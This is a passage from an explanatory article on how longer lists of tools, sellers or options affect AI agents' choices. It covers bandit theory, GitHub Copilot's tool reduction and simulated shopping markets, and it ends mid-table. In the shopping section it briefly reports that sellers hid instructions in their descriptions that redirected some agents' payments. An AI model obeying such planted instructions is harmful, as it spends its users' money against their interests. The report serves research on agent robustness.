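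The unmasked agents eventually recovered, so the final scores differ less than this suggests. With the largest network, the masked agent scored 45.6 and the unmasked one 43.9. But without its mask after training, the masked agent scored only −0.9, because it had never needed to learn when an action was possible. Zabounidis and colleagues then trained an agent with a mask and also taught it to predict which actions were possible. When it used its own predictions in place of the mask, it scored 43.2, about as well as an agent trained without one.

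*VAM* (2026) applies masking to a language model learning chess by listing the allowed moves in words. A move outside the list earns a penalty and ends the attempt. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is never to make such a move, as with an ordinary mask. But Huang and Ontañón's experiments show that a penalty can still be a much worse way to reach that policy than a mask. The trainer can also change the list between attempts to make the model explore moves it would otherwise neglect.

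### Why exploring costs more with more actions

A mask saves an agent from having to learn by trial which moves don't work. The standard model of how much an agent loses during such learning is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. An agent chooses among $K$ machines $T$ times. Each machine pays a random amount with its own average, which the agent doesn't know. The agent's regret is how much less it earns in expectation than if it had always played the best machine.

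Suppose the payments vary by about 1 around their averages. Detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two averages takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ tries on each machine, so checking all of them takes about $K/\Delta^2$. With only $T$ tries, the agent cannot reliably detect differences smaller than about $\sqrt{K/T}$. If it loses that much on each of $T$ tries, its regret is about

$$T \times \sqrt{K/T} = \sqrt{KT}.$$

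A standard theorem shows that no method can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor when $T$ is at least $K$. Going from 10 machines to 40 doubles the worst-case regret, and the agent needs four times as many tries to bring its average loss per try back to its earlier level.

The harm from extra options can grow faster when one mistake ruins a whole attempt. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) considers an agent that faces a row of doors, only one of which opens. A wrong guess ends the attempt, and the agent loses everything it could have earned. If it never tries the same door twice, it fails an average of 4.5 times before finding the right one among 10 doors, and 19.5 times among 40.

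Better planning can reduce this loss. In a second example, some of the wrong doors lead to a long corridor that gives almost as much reward as the right door, and at the end of it the agent can safely test which door is right. An agent that always tries the most promising untested door never uses the corridor and keeps wasting whole attempts. An agent that plans its exploration takes the corridor and gives up only a little reward each time. Reboul and colleagues also point out that making a mask can be the most demanding step. In civil engineering, for instance, checking whether a change to a building's design is permissible may require extensive simulations.

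### Picking the best option with noisy judgement

Even if evaluation takes no time or compute, it may be inaccurate. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The chooser scores each option at its true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest score.

With two options, the difference between the scores averages 1 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the better option wins with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, about 76%. Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $n$ options, the probability is

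$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-1)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The first factor describes how likely the good option is to score $x$, and the second is the chance that all the others score less.

| Number of options | Chance of picking the good one | Average score of the option picked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 34% | 1.75 |
| 40 | 15% | 2.23 |

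The good option is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so the chooser's average payoff equals the chance of picking the good option. As the list grows, the chosen option looks better, but its average actual value falls from 0.76 to 0.15.

Smith and Winkler (2006) called the gap between the two the optimizer's curse. Even if every score is right on average, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed. They proposed moving each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the score, and moving the less reliable ones further. In this example, all the scores are equally reliable, so the correction makes the chooser less optimistic but does not change which option comes first.

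The curse alone is therefore no reason to shorten a list. Suppose instead that the options' true values are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise is unchanged. The chosen option is then worth 0.40 on average with two options, 1.09 with ten and 1.53 with forty. The chooser still overestimates its value by a factor of two, but does much better with a longer list. Extra options were harmful in the first case because they were all worse than the best option already there, and the chooser could not tell which they were.

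### What the pruner has to know

In the first case, cutting the list from 40 options to 10 at random makes the chooser less likely to find the good option. With ten options, the chooser is right 34% of the time if the good option is among them, but it survives a random cut only a quarter of the time. The chooser therefore finds it with a probability of $0.25 \times 0.34$, or about 9%, compared with 15% from the full list. The random cut does worse because it ignores the scores, which contain some information.

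Cutting to ten options helps only if the good option survives more than 44% of the time, since $0.44 \times 0.34$ is about 0.15. If the pruner scores every option itself, with noise as large as the chooser's but independent of it, and keeps the top ten, the good option survives about 62% of the time and the chooser picks it about 21% of the time. So the pruner can help without being a better judge than the chooser. But if the pruner reuses the chooser's scores, the cut changes nothing, because the highest-scoring option always survives.

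Pruning therefore helps when it uses information that the agent choosing a move lacks or would have to do extra work to learn. A mask contains the rules of the game, a learned policy reflects experience of earlier games, and alpha-beta search uses results from moves it has already examined. Shortening a language model's list of tools helps under the same condition.

The chooser can sometimes use this knowledge better without pruning. If it averaged the pruner's scores with its own and considered all 40 options, it would find the good one about 25% of the time, compared with 21% after the cut. That fits the monotonicity argument, since the chooser here gets all the information without spending time or computation. With the cut, the chooser has to evaluate only ten options, which matters if its own evaluations take a lot of either.

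Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid and the player chooses one burning tile to put out at each step. An AI system scored the burning tiles and blocked those that scored too far below the best one. The researchers varied the cutoff, from allowing almost only the top-scoring tile to allowing every tile.

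The best results came from a fairly strict setting that still left players some choice. Players with this setting did about 30% better, measured by how much forest burned, than players who could choose any tile, and about 2% better than the AI on its own. Most of the 30% gain is explained by the AI being a much better player than the average person. The 2% gain over the AI suggests that people still improved the results by choosing among its top candidates.

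The optimizer's curse may have inflated the 2% figure, because Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of settings and reported the best. The 30% gain is too large for this alone to explain. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's recommendations but could ignore them, so it does not show whether players needed the other tiles blocked or would have done as well with advice alone.

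## Coding agents given shorter tool lists

A coding agent's developers decide how many tools it sees. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot came with about 40 built-in tools in the editor VS Code, from general command-line utilities to specialised ones for Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). Users could add hundreds more through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting tools to LLM agents. In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, GitHub reports that Copilot did better when it started with only 13 tools.

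### From 40 tools to 13

GitHub used usage statistics and performance data to pick the 13 core tools. They let the model view a project's structure, search the project, read and edit files, and run terminal commands. GitHub put the remaining built-in tools into four groups, for notebooks, the web, the VS Code workspace and testing. Each group appears in the model's tool list as a single entry, which the model can open to see the tools inside.

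On benchmarks including SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, success rates rose by 2 to 5 percentage points with the models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a live test, responses began 190 milliseconds sooner on average and finished 400 milliseconds sooner. With the full list, the agent had ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and called tools it did not need. GitHub attributes the 2-to-5-point gain to the shorter list in one place and to the list plus a new routing system in another. It also gives no margin of error, so it is unclear how much the list contributed by itself.

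Most of the tools taken off the list were hidden rather than removed, and the model could still reach them by opening a group. It could often do without them, because a terminal command can run a project's tests as well as a testing tool can. Copilot therefore gained from having less to read at each step and could still do almost everything it could before.

### Routing requests to hidden tools

When tools are hidden in groups, the model has to guess which group contains the one it needs. When a user asked Copilot to fix a bug and merge the fix into another branch of the project, the model often opened the search tools, then the documentation tools, then the local version-control tools, before it found the merge tool in a group of tools for GitHub's website. Each wrong guess took time and gave the agent another chance to fail.

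GitHub's solution, embedding-guided routing, works as follows:

1. Software turns each tool into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It groups tools with similar embeddings, and a language model writes a summary of each group.
3. When a request arrives, the software turns that into an embedding too and compares it with those of the tools and groups.
4. It shows the model the closest matches immediately, even if they are deep inside a group.

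For the second step, GitHub measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If a merge tool is at (0.8, 0.6), a branch tool at (0.6, 0.8) and a notebook tool at (0.8, −0.6), the merge tool's similarity is 0.96 to the branch tool and 0.28 to the notebook tool, so the merge and branch tools belong in the same group. GitHub originally used a language model to group the tools, but it was slow, sometimes made too many groups and sometimes left out a tool.

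To compare methods, GitHub measured how often the tool the model needed was already in its visible list. The figure was 69.0% with a fixed default list, 87.5% when a language model selected the tools and 94.5% with embeddings. In the remaining 5.5% of cases, the model still has to open a group, which takes extra time. If GitHub had removed the unlisted tools instead of hiding them, the model would have had to do the task another way or leave it unfinished.

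Routing also seems to work in everyday use. The standard version of VS Code, which used the old method, had opened the right group in advance for 19% of tool calls. The preview version, which used embeddings, had done so for 72%. This comparison is rough because people who install preview versions may do different work.

### How a long list does harm

Researchers at Microsoft call the general problem tool-space interference. Easterbrook and Payne's *Tool-space Interference* defines it as what happens when adding an otherwise reasonable tool or agent makes the whole system worse at its task. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) gives the example of Magentic-One, a team of agents that can use a web browser and a terminal. If a developer adds GitHub tools, the team has three ways to do the same job and has to choose among them at every step. Mixing them can also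 cause problems, because switching branches in the browser does not switch the branch in the terminal.

Microsoft's researchers also inspected 1,470 MCP servers, which are programs that each offer a set of tools. They found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, including 32 called "search". Some software refuses to run when two tools have the same name, which alerts the developer. Near-duplicates such as "web_search", "websearch" and "google_search" cause no such error, but the model can easily pick the wrong one. Most servers offered four tools or fewer, while the largest offered 256. OpenAI allowed developers at most 128 and suggested fewer than 20. The survey did not test how agents performed with these servers, but one study that Microsoft Research cites found that large tool sets lowered performance by up to 85% for some models.

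A long list also takes up context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once, because each tool comes with a description and a specification of the inputs it accepts. According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, tool definitions and results can sometimes use more than 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before the agent has read the user's request.

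Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured the tokens and time used by long tool lists at Alibaba Cloud, where a single service can have hundreds of tools. The definitions of 120 networking tools took up over 166,000 tokens in two of Alibaba's Qwen models. One of the models took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its inputs when given 120 tools, and more than 200 seconds when given 180.

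Accuracy also fell with longer lists. On a public benchmark, a Qwen model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from a list of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. In a separate measurement on the company's own tools, longer lists led to more wrong choices and more malformed calls, such as those with invalid inputs. The share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

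The noisy-choice model in the previous section predicts errors in choosing a tool, but not the malformed or missing calls. Li and colleagues compare these failures to models' tendency to overlook information in the middle of a long text. GitHub observed another kind of failure, unneeded calls, and a later section shows that even one unneeded tool can cause them.

### How short is too short?

A short list makes choosing easier, but it may leave out the right tool. Li and colleagues express the trade-off as

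$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{chance the right tool is listed} \times \text{accuracy when it is listed}.$$

They had software pick the most relevant tools from a catalogue of 3,616, then asked a model to choose one of them.

| Tools shown | Right tool listed | Right choice when listed | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 75.7% |
| 15 | 98.2% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 81.0% | 80.0% |

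Increasing the list from 5 tools to 15 made the model slightly worse at choosing, but the right tool was missing much less often. Increasing it to 50 gained almost nothing more. At least within this range, making the list too short did more harm than making it too long.

The best length may also vary from one request to the next. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to choose it. Ordinary search software first ranked 370 functions by how well they matched a request. The program then went down the ranking one function at a time and decided when to stop. If the right function was among the $K$ it had reached, out of $N$ in total, it earned

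$$\log_2 \frac{N}{K}.$$

A list of $K$ functions picked at random from $N$ would include the right one with probability $K/N$. A shorter list is less likely to succeed by luck, so the program gets a larger reward when it does succeed. With 370 functions, the reward is 8.5 for a successful list of one, 6.2 for a list of five and 2.9 for a list of fifty.

The researchers then gave the lists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to pick exactly one function for each of 120 requests.

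| List shown | Right tool listed | Right choice when listed | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Always one | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

The rise from 87.1% to 93.1% that Repantis and colleagues emphasise compares accuracy on different sets of requests. The adaptive lists more often left out the right tool on harder requests, and requests with the right tool missing did not count against Claude's accuracy. Overall, lists of five tools did slightly better than the adaptive lists.

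The adaptive lists did worse on the harder requests. On the 78 requests where the search software had ranked the right function first, Claude got about 75 right with the adaptive lists and 74 with five tools. On the 23 where the right function ranked second to fifth, it got about 11 right with the adaptive lists and 14 with five tools. The total difference is two requests, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the adaptive lists improved the final result, although they achieved nearly the same accuracy with less than half as many tools.

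How well the tools are ranked matters at least as much as how many are shown. In another test with 100 candidate tools, keyword search ranked the right tool first for 33% of requests, and the program learned to show about 81 tools. Embeddings ranked the right tool first for 60% of requests, and with them the program showed about two. This fits the condition for useful pruning in the previous section, that whoever shortens the list needs to know something about which options are good.

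Even a good ranking can miss tools that a request does not mention. To set up a load balancer, which spreads traffic across several servers, an agent may first have to create a private network. At Alibaba, a search among 394 tools returned all the tools such a task needed in only 29% of cases. Letting the model search again raised this to 73%, but it never found all the tools for tasks that needed five or more.

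Li and colleagues solved this by working out in advance which tools depend on each other and automatically adding any missing tools. Their system then found the full set every time. The test's correct answers seem to have come from the same dependencies, so the perfect score may be less impressive than it looks.

### When the full list works as well or better

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) compared short and full tool lists on questions about tables of data. The full list had 100 simple tools, such as one that calculates an average and one that filters rows. The short list for each question had only the tools used in a solution known to work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

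| Model | Easy, sufficient tools | Easy, all tools | Hard, sufficient tools | Hard, all tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.0 | 98.3 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1 | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6 | 93.7 | 59.2 | 58.7 |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0 | 46.1 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8 | 11.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The number in each name gives the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The small models did much better with fewer tools, at least on easy questions. The large ones mostly did better with all 100 tools, even though the full list included many descriptions they did not need.

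Unlike Copilot's hidden tools, the tools missing here were unreachable. A large model might have needed one of them to solve a question in a different way or to check a column name after an error. The result therefore shows that removing every tool outside one known solution can hurt a capable model more than it helps, but it doesn't show that large models benefit from irrelevant tools.

The number of tools is also a poor measure of what an agent can do. When K and colleagues let gpt-oss-120B write its own Python code, it answered 94.0% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 69.6% when it had to use the 100 tools. The comparison favours code, because they had kept only questions on which several AI-written programs agreed. Still, one general tool can replace many narrow ones, which helps explain why Copilot could manage with 13 tools, including a terminal.

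*ToolDreamer* (Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found little harm from longer tool lists. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 between 10 and 128 tools and Qwen3 between 10 and 50, and each model called the right tool with the right inputs about equally often at every list length. Qwen3 ran out of context beyond 50 tools, and OpenAI's service accepted no more than 128. The researchers chose the extra tools at random, so most were probably easy to tell apart from the right one, as a currency converter is from a weather forecast tool.

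Random tools can still hurt performance in longer tasks. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-4.1, but on tasks that required several calls. Success fell as they added more tools, up to about 150, of which 90% were random ones from other categories. One likely reason is that small errors compound over several calls.

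Sengupta and colleagues' main proposal is for catalogues too large to show an agent. A language model first describes tools that would be useful for the request, and the software then searches for real tools that resemble those descriptions. For example, someone planning a barbecue may not mention the weather, but a language model can infer that a forecast would help. With this method and a search model trained for it, the top ten results included an average of 54% of the tools a request needed, compared with 50% for a model trained on the requests alone. An agent that can search a catalogue of thousands of tools only once will therefore often lack a tool it needs.

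### Do better models still need shorter lists?

Microsoft Research expected the problem to ease with each generation of models, and the difference between large and small models in InData is consistent with that. But fairly recent models still have trouble. Copilot's short list helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose from five tools, it picked the right one only 61% of the time on the 23 requests where that tool did not rank first.

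Some of those mistakes may come from the catalogue rather than the model. Repantis and colleagues built it by pooling functions from separate test questions, so it included near-duplicates such as "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area". A model that picks the wrong one may still have picked a function that would do the job, and better judgement would not help it choose between two tools that are effectively the same.

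By June 2026, GitHub's main stated reason for keeping tool lists short had changed to token efficiency. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) describes a system called tool search, which keeps the most common tools loaded and shows the model only brief information about the rest. The model searches for a tool when it needs one, and only then reads the full definition.

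In a four-day experiment, tool search reduced a typical user's token use per session by 9% with GPT-5.4 and 11% with GPT-5.5. Responses finished about 5% sooner. A similar change with Anthropic's models reduced token use by about 18%. The article gives no figures for how hiding the definitions affected task success, although it says GitHub usually checks that success holds steady or improves.

Those savings apply even when the model is good at choosing tools, because an unneeded definition still takes up space that the user pays for. The accuracy benefit is less certain. The newest models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026, so the results don't show how much accuracy, if any, later models lose to a long list.

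### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on where the agent fails. If it picks the wrong visible tool or enters the wrong inputs, better descriptions may help without hiding any tools. Guo and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks up when a scientific work was published. An agent entered "Law of Universal Gravitation" without success. Once the description specified that the tool needs a work's full title, the agent entered the title of Newton's *Principia*.

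Guo and colleagues trained a model to rewrite descriptions in this way. In tests with up to about 150 extra tools, the new descriptions reduced the loss of accuracy by 29%. On another benchmark, they raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 2.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.4. The rewriting model may sometimes add a restriction that the tool does not have, which could stop an agent from making a valid call.

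Instructions can matter more than the number of tools. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how GitHub replaced its reviewing agent's four tools for exploring code with three that other Copilot products already used. The agent then cost more to run and caught fewer problems, because the new instructions encouraged it to browse the whole project. GitHub rewrote them to make the agent start from the proposed change and read only what it needed to check. Reviews then cost about 20% less than with the old tools, with no sign of lower quality. Similar instructions did not help Copilot's command-line agent as much, since its users often want it to explore.

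If the definitions take up too much context, tool search or routing is a better fit. Both keep rarely used tools available, so a mistake by the software usually delays the task instead of making it fail. However, Li and colleagues found that when the list changes, agents sometimes remember a tool from an earlier task and try to call it after it has been removed. Copilot reduces this risk by keeping a tool available for the rest of the conversation once the model has found it.

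Removing tools makes most sense when they are duplicates or never help, or when a small model is doing a narrow job. Developers should test a shorter list by counting completed tasks, since it can make the model more accurate with the tools it has but cause it to finish fewer tasks. Of these remedies, only removal stops an agent from taking an action it should never take, such as making a payment.

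## Shopping agents shown more sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that shop for people in a simulated market. Customers generally did worse when their agents saw more sellers. A long tool list can also make an LLM agent choose badly, but sellers, unlike tools, compete to be chosen and reply to the agent's messages.

### How the market works

Each customer has an assistant agent that buys for them, and each business has an agent that sells for it. A purchase goes like this:

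1. The customer's agent receives a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.
2. It searches and gets a list of businesses with short descriptions.
3. It writes to some of them to ask about prices and amenities.
4. The businesses answer, and some send an order proposal with items and prices.
5. The agent pays for a proposal.

The customer's payoff is

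$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $P$ is the price paid, $V$ is what the customer would pay at most to have the whole request met, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes every required item and amenity and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set $V$ at twice the average price of the items. Consumer welfare is the sum of these payoffs over all completed purchases.

If flautas cost 11 dollars on average, $V$ is 22. An agent that pays 10 dollars at a restaurant that has everything the customer wants gains the customer 12. If the restaurant has no live music, the customer loses 10. One bad purchase cancels out roughly one good one, so welfare falls faster than the share of good purchases. If all agents paid the average price, a drop from 95% good purchases to 75% would cut welfare by 44%.

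### More results, lower welfare

In the main test of list length, 100 customers shopped among 300 Mexican restaurants using an ordinary keyword search. The researchers varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. In a talk on the page for Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, one researcher said the team had expected welfare to rise with more results.

The table combines percentages from the paper with approximate levels from a blog post, Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*. The best possible welfare was about 2,200.

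| Model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Fall | Messages per customer, 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 4% | 5–10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 8% | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | 21% | over 110 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 44% | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 65% | 10–15 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that limits how much it thinks before acting. The blog post's text gives its final welfare as 1,400, but the accompanying chart shows 1,100, which is consistent with the paper's 44%. GPT-5 was the best of the five models with 3 results and the second worst with 100, so a comparison of shopping agents can depend heavily on how many results they are shown.

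Most models contacted only a few restaurants, no matter how many they were shown. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers' welfare still fell by about a fifth.

The market's design helps explain why the longer lists did so little good. The researchers created each restaurant around one customer's order, with three restaurants per customer, and chose the orders so that a meal made for one customer would not satisfy another. Most of the extra 97 results were therefore restaurants meant for somebody else, whereas in a real city the fortieth result might serve the same meal at a lower price. The experiment mainly tested whether agents can ignore unsuitable sellers, and the noisy-choice model also predicts that a longer list does harm when the added sellers are unsuitable.

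### Why did the agents buy worse meals?

One possible cause is that agents tend to accept the first offer. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues recorded which of three proposals each agent accepted. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first one 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), a test of agents' memory, GPT-5-mini bought the first moisturizer it opened, for $19.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept looking and found a suitable one for $13.45.

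But this habit alone can't explain the table, because GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions, and its customers lost the least from longer lists. Taking the first offer does harm only if bad offers tend to arrive early. Suppose an agent writes to ten restaurants, three of which suit the customer, and all ten make offers in random order. If the agent takes the first offer, it gets a suitable meal 30% of the time. If it had written only to the three suitable restaurants, any offer would have suited the customer.

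Bansal and colleagues suggest this combination as an explanation. It attributes much of the effect to which businesses the agent writes to, which fits the models' results better. Sonnet 4 sent only slightly more messages than GPT-4.1, but it often wrote to businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted. GPT-4.1 seems to have guessed better from the descriptions which businesses did. However, this only compares models that differ in many other ways.

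The order of the search results is a second possible cause. When the researchers listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked each position about equally often, but a test with three results can't rule out an effect in a list of 100. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave smaller models up to 160 possible answers to a question. With 160 possible medical diagnoses, three models took 46% to 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly.

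The extra text in longer lists is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses. Gemini exchanged by far the most messages but lost much less than Sonnet 4. Lin and colleagues tested the effect of length directly by adding irrelevant text to questions that asked models to pick out a relevant passage. With 7,520 extra tokens, the accuracy of three models stayed the same or rose by up to 2.5 percentage points. Going from 5 options to 160 lowered their accuracy by 8, 33 and 59 points. The added text was only about half as long as a prompt with 160 options, so length may still matter somewhat.

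Longer lists are also more likely to include misleading sellers. Bansal and colleagues studied such sellers in a separate experiment, so these sellers don't account for the losses in the table. Some businesses in that experiment invented awards or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, while hidden instructions could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments. If 2% of sellers can fool a particular agent, a random list of 3 includes at least one of them 6% of the time, and a list of 100 does so 87% of the time. Some newer agents are also vulnerable. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) covers 6,156 shopping trips by nine models, and Claude Opus was the only model that never bought an obviously fake deal.

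The published results make it unlikely that either first offers or text length alone explains the harm. They don't show how much harm came from writing to the wrong restaurants and how much from accepting their offers too soon. A researcher could find out by holding back all proposals until every restaurant had answered, then showing them to the agent together in random order. If welfare recovered, the harm came from accepting offers too soon.

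### Newer models in bigger shops

Some newer agents can handle far longer lists. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built simulated online shops in which exactly one product was best for each request. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 90% of runs. The test differed from the Magentic experiment in that the agent browsed a website instead of writing to sellers, used high reasoning effort, and had only five shopping tasks. The agent could also filter and sort the products, which may be why the long list did so little harm.

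Sorting doesn't help when an agent has to read and compare every option. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose the right medical diagnosis 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160 and 49% with 640.

Li, Epperson and colleagues then added common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, rankings that favoured certain products, and costs that appeared late. The products and their prices stayed the same. In all 50 runs, GPT-5.6-Sol now stopped on the first of the 88 pages and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one.

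Sponsored products had an advantage only partly because agents saw them more. In a smaller shop, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents had looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

Agents were harder to sway with sales techniques when they reasoned more. With about 70 products and all the sales techniques in use, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product 52% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. GPT-5's 44% loss in Magentic was measured at minimal reasoning, so it may overstate what the model would lose with more reasoning.

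Order effects persist. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards early options among shopping agents. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, treats the first-proposal effect as something a model must overcome before its choices reveal any preferences.

### Choice overload in people

Bansal and colleagues call their result a paradox of choice, a phrase from research on people. In the best-known experiment, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store. More shoppers came to the table when it held 24 jams than when it held 6, but only 3% of those who saw 24 bought one, compared with 30% of those who saw 6. In another of their experiments, people rated their choice 5.5 out of 7 when they chose from 30 chocolates and 6.3 when they chose from 6.

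These effects are not typical. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found the near-zero average effect mentioned in the first section. Scheibehenne had also tried the jam experiment in a German supermarket and found no overload. The three researchers suggest that overload occurs only when people have no clear prior preferences and no option is obviously best, though even then it does not always occur.

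Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) later identified four conditions that make overload more likely: the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, and they want to decide with little effort. On people's uncertainty about what they want, *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) adds that experts filter large amounts of information better than novices.

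Each agent in Magentic was told to meet a list of requirements at the lowest price, so its goal was clear and there was a best restaurant to find. People should cope well with a long list under those conditions, so the human research gives little reason to expect the agents' losses.

The experiments on people and on agents also measure different things. No jam is the correct choice, so a shopper who leaves without one may have made a sensible decision. People can even be less satisfied with a better choice, if a table of 30 chocolates raises their expectations more than it improves the chocolate they pick. Magentic's measure of consumer welfare doesn't include regret or disappointment, and a customer who sends an agent to buy dinner has no reason to mind how many restaurants it rejected. Welfare fell because agents bought the wrong meal, paid too much or missed a good purchase.

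Some experiments on people come closer to measuring quality. For example, Iyengar and Lepper found that people wrote worse essays when they had more topics to choose from.

### Cap the list, rank it better or search longer?

Every model in the table did better with 3 results than with 100, so a customer using one of them in that market would have benefited from capping the list. A cap works if the search puts a good seller near the top. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare. No real search engine can identify the best matches in advance, so their result is an upper limit on what better ranking could achieve.

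*Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why ranking can help a chooser who wants to avoid regret. When there are many similar options, such a chooser searches less for fear of putting effort into the wrong ones. A recommendation gives them somewhere to start.

But the company that ranks the list may be paid to put other products first. GPT-5.6-Sol in effect capped its own list by stopping on the first page, which never included the best product. A cap is therefore risky in a shop that sells its top positions, unless the customer can get the ranking from someone else.

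Telling the agent to search longer helps little. Li, Epperson and colleagues added instructions to search broadly and check everything before buying. The agents took almost twice as many steps, but in the large shop with sales techniques, GPT-5.6-Sol still bought the best product only 13% of the time. It reached 80% with software that had it write down the customer's requirements before browsing and gave it a verification tool to use before paying. The tool required the agent to justify, from what it had seen, that its search was complete, and to check whether any missing fact could change its choice. The tool alone raised the success rate from 0% to 67%.

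With this help, agents took 2.3 times as many steps as they did without it. The help also requires a capable model. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B succeeded only 4% of the time with the same software, in a shop with far fewer products.

An agent can also keep a long list and compare a few options at a time. It can split 160 sellers into 16 groups of ten, pick the best of each group, and repeat with the winners until one is left. That takes 19 comparisons of up to ten sellers each. Lin and colleagues found that a method like this raised a small model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points with 160 options. Shuffling the list several times and combining the answers helped about as much.

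Customers should also word their requests carefully. Li, Epperson and colleagues asked agents for products with two qualities, such as a laptop that was both light and long-lasting, without saying which quality mattered more. Of the products they had seen, agents usually bought the one that was best on the quality mentioned first. In *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a test of eight models at McGill University. Agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and looking at product details carried a cost. A customer who wants the cheapest coffee per gram should say so, and should have the agent compare the full price per gram before it pays.

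## Questions that models answer only when no tool is present, and what capability scores measure

A shopping agent comparing 100 sellers has many chances to choose badly, but even one unneeded tool can stop a model from answering a question it gets right without tools. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens.

### One unneeded tool

Paturi and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten domains such as weather, chemistry and currencies. Each domain had one tool. The first question in a pair called for the tool, such as one about the current weather in Paris. The second was on the same subject, but the tool was no help and the model could answer from memory, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

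Six models answered the second question with no tool, with the tool available, and with the tool available after they had used it for the first question. The first run is the no-tool control. If a model answers correctly there, ignorance can't explain its failure in the other runs. Nobody told the models to use the tool or to avoid it.

The share of correct answers was 98.2% with no tool and 63.5% with the unneeded tool available. The table gives the percentages for each model. Its last column gives the percentage correct when the tool was available and the prompt included an extra instruction, described below.

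| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct, after using the tool | Correct, tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
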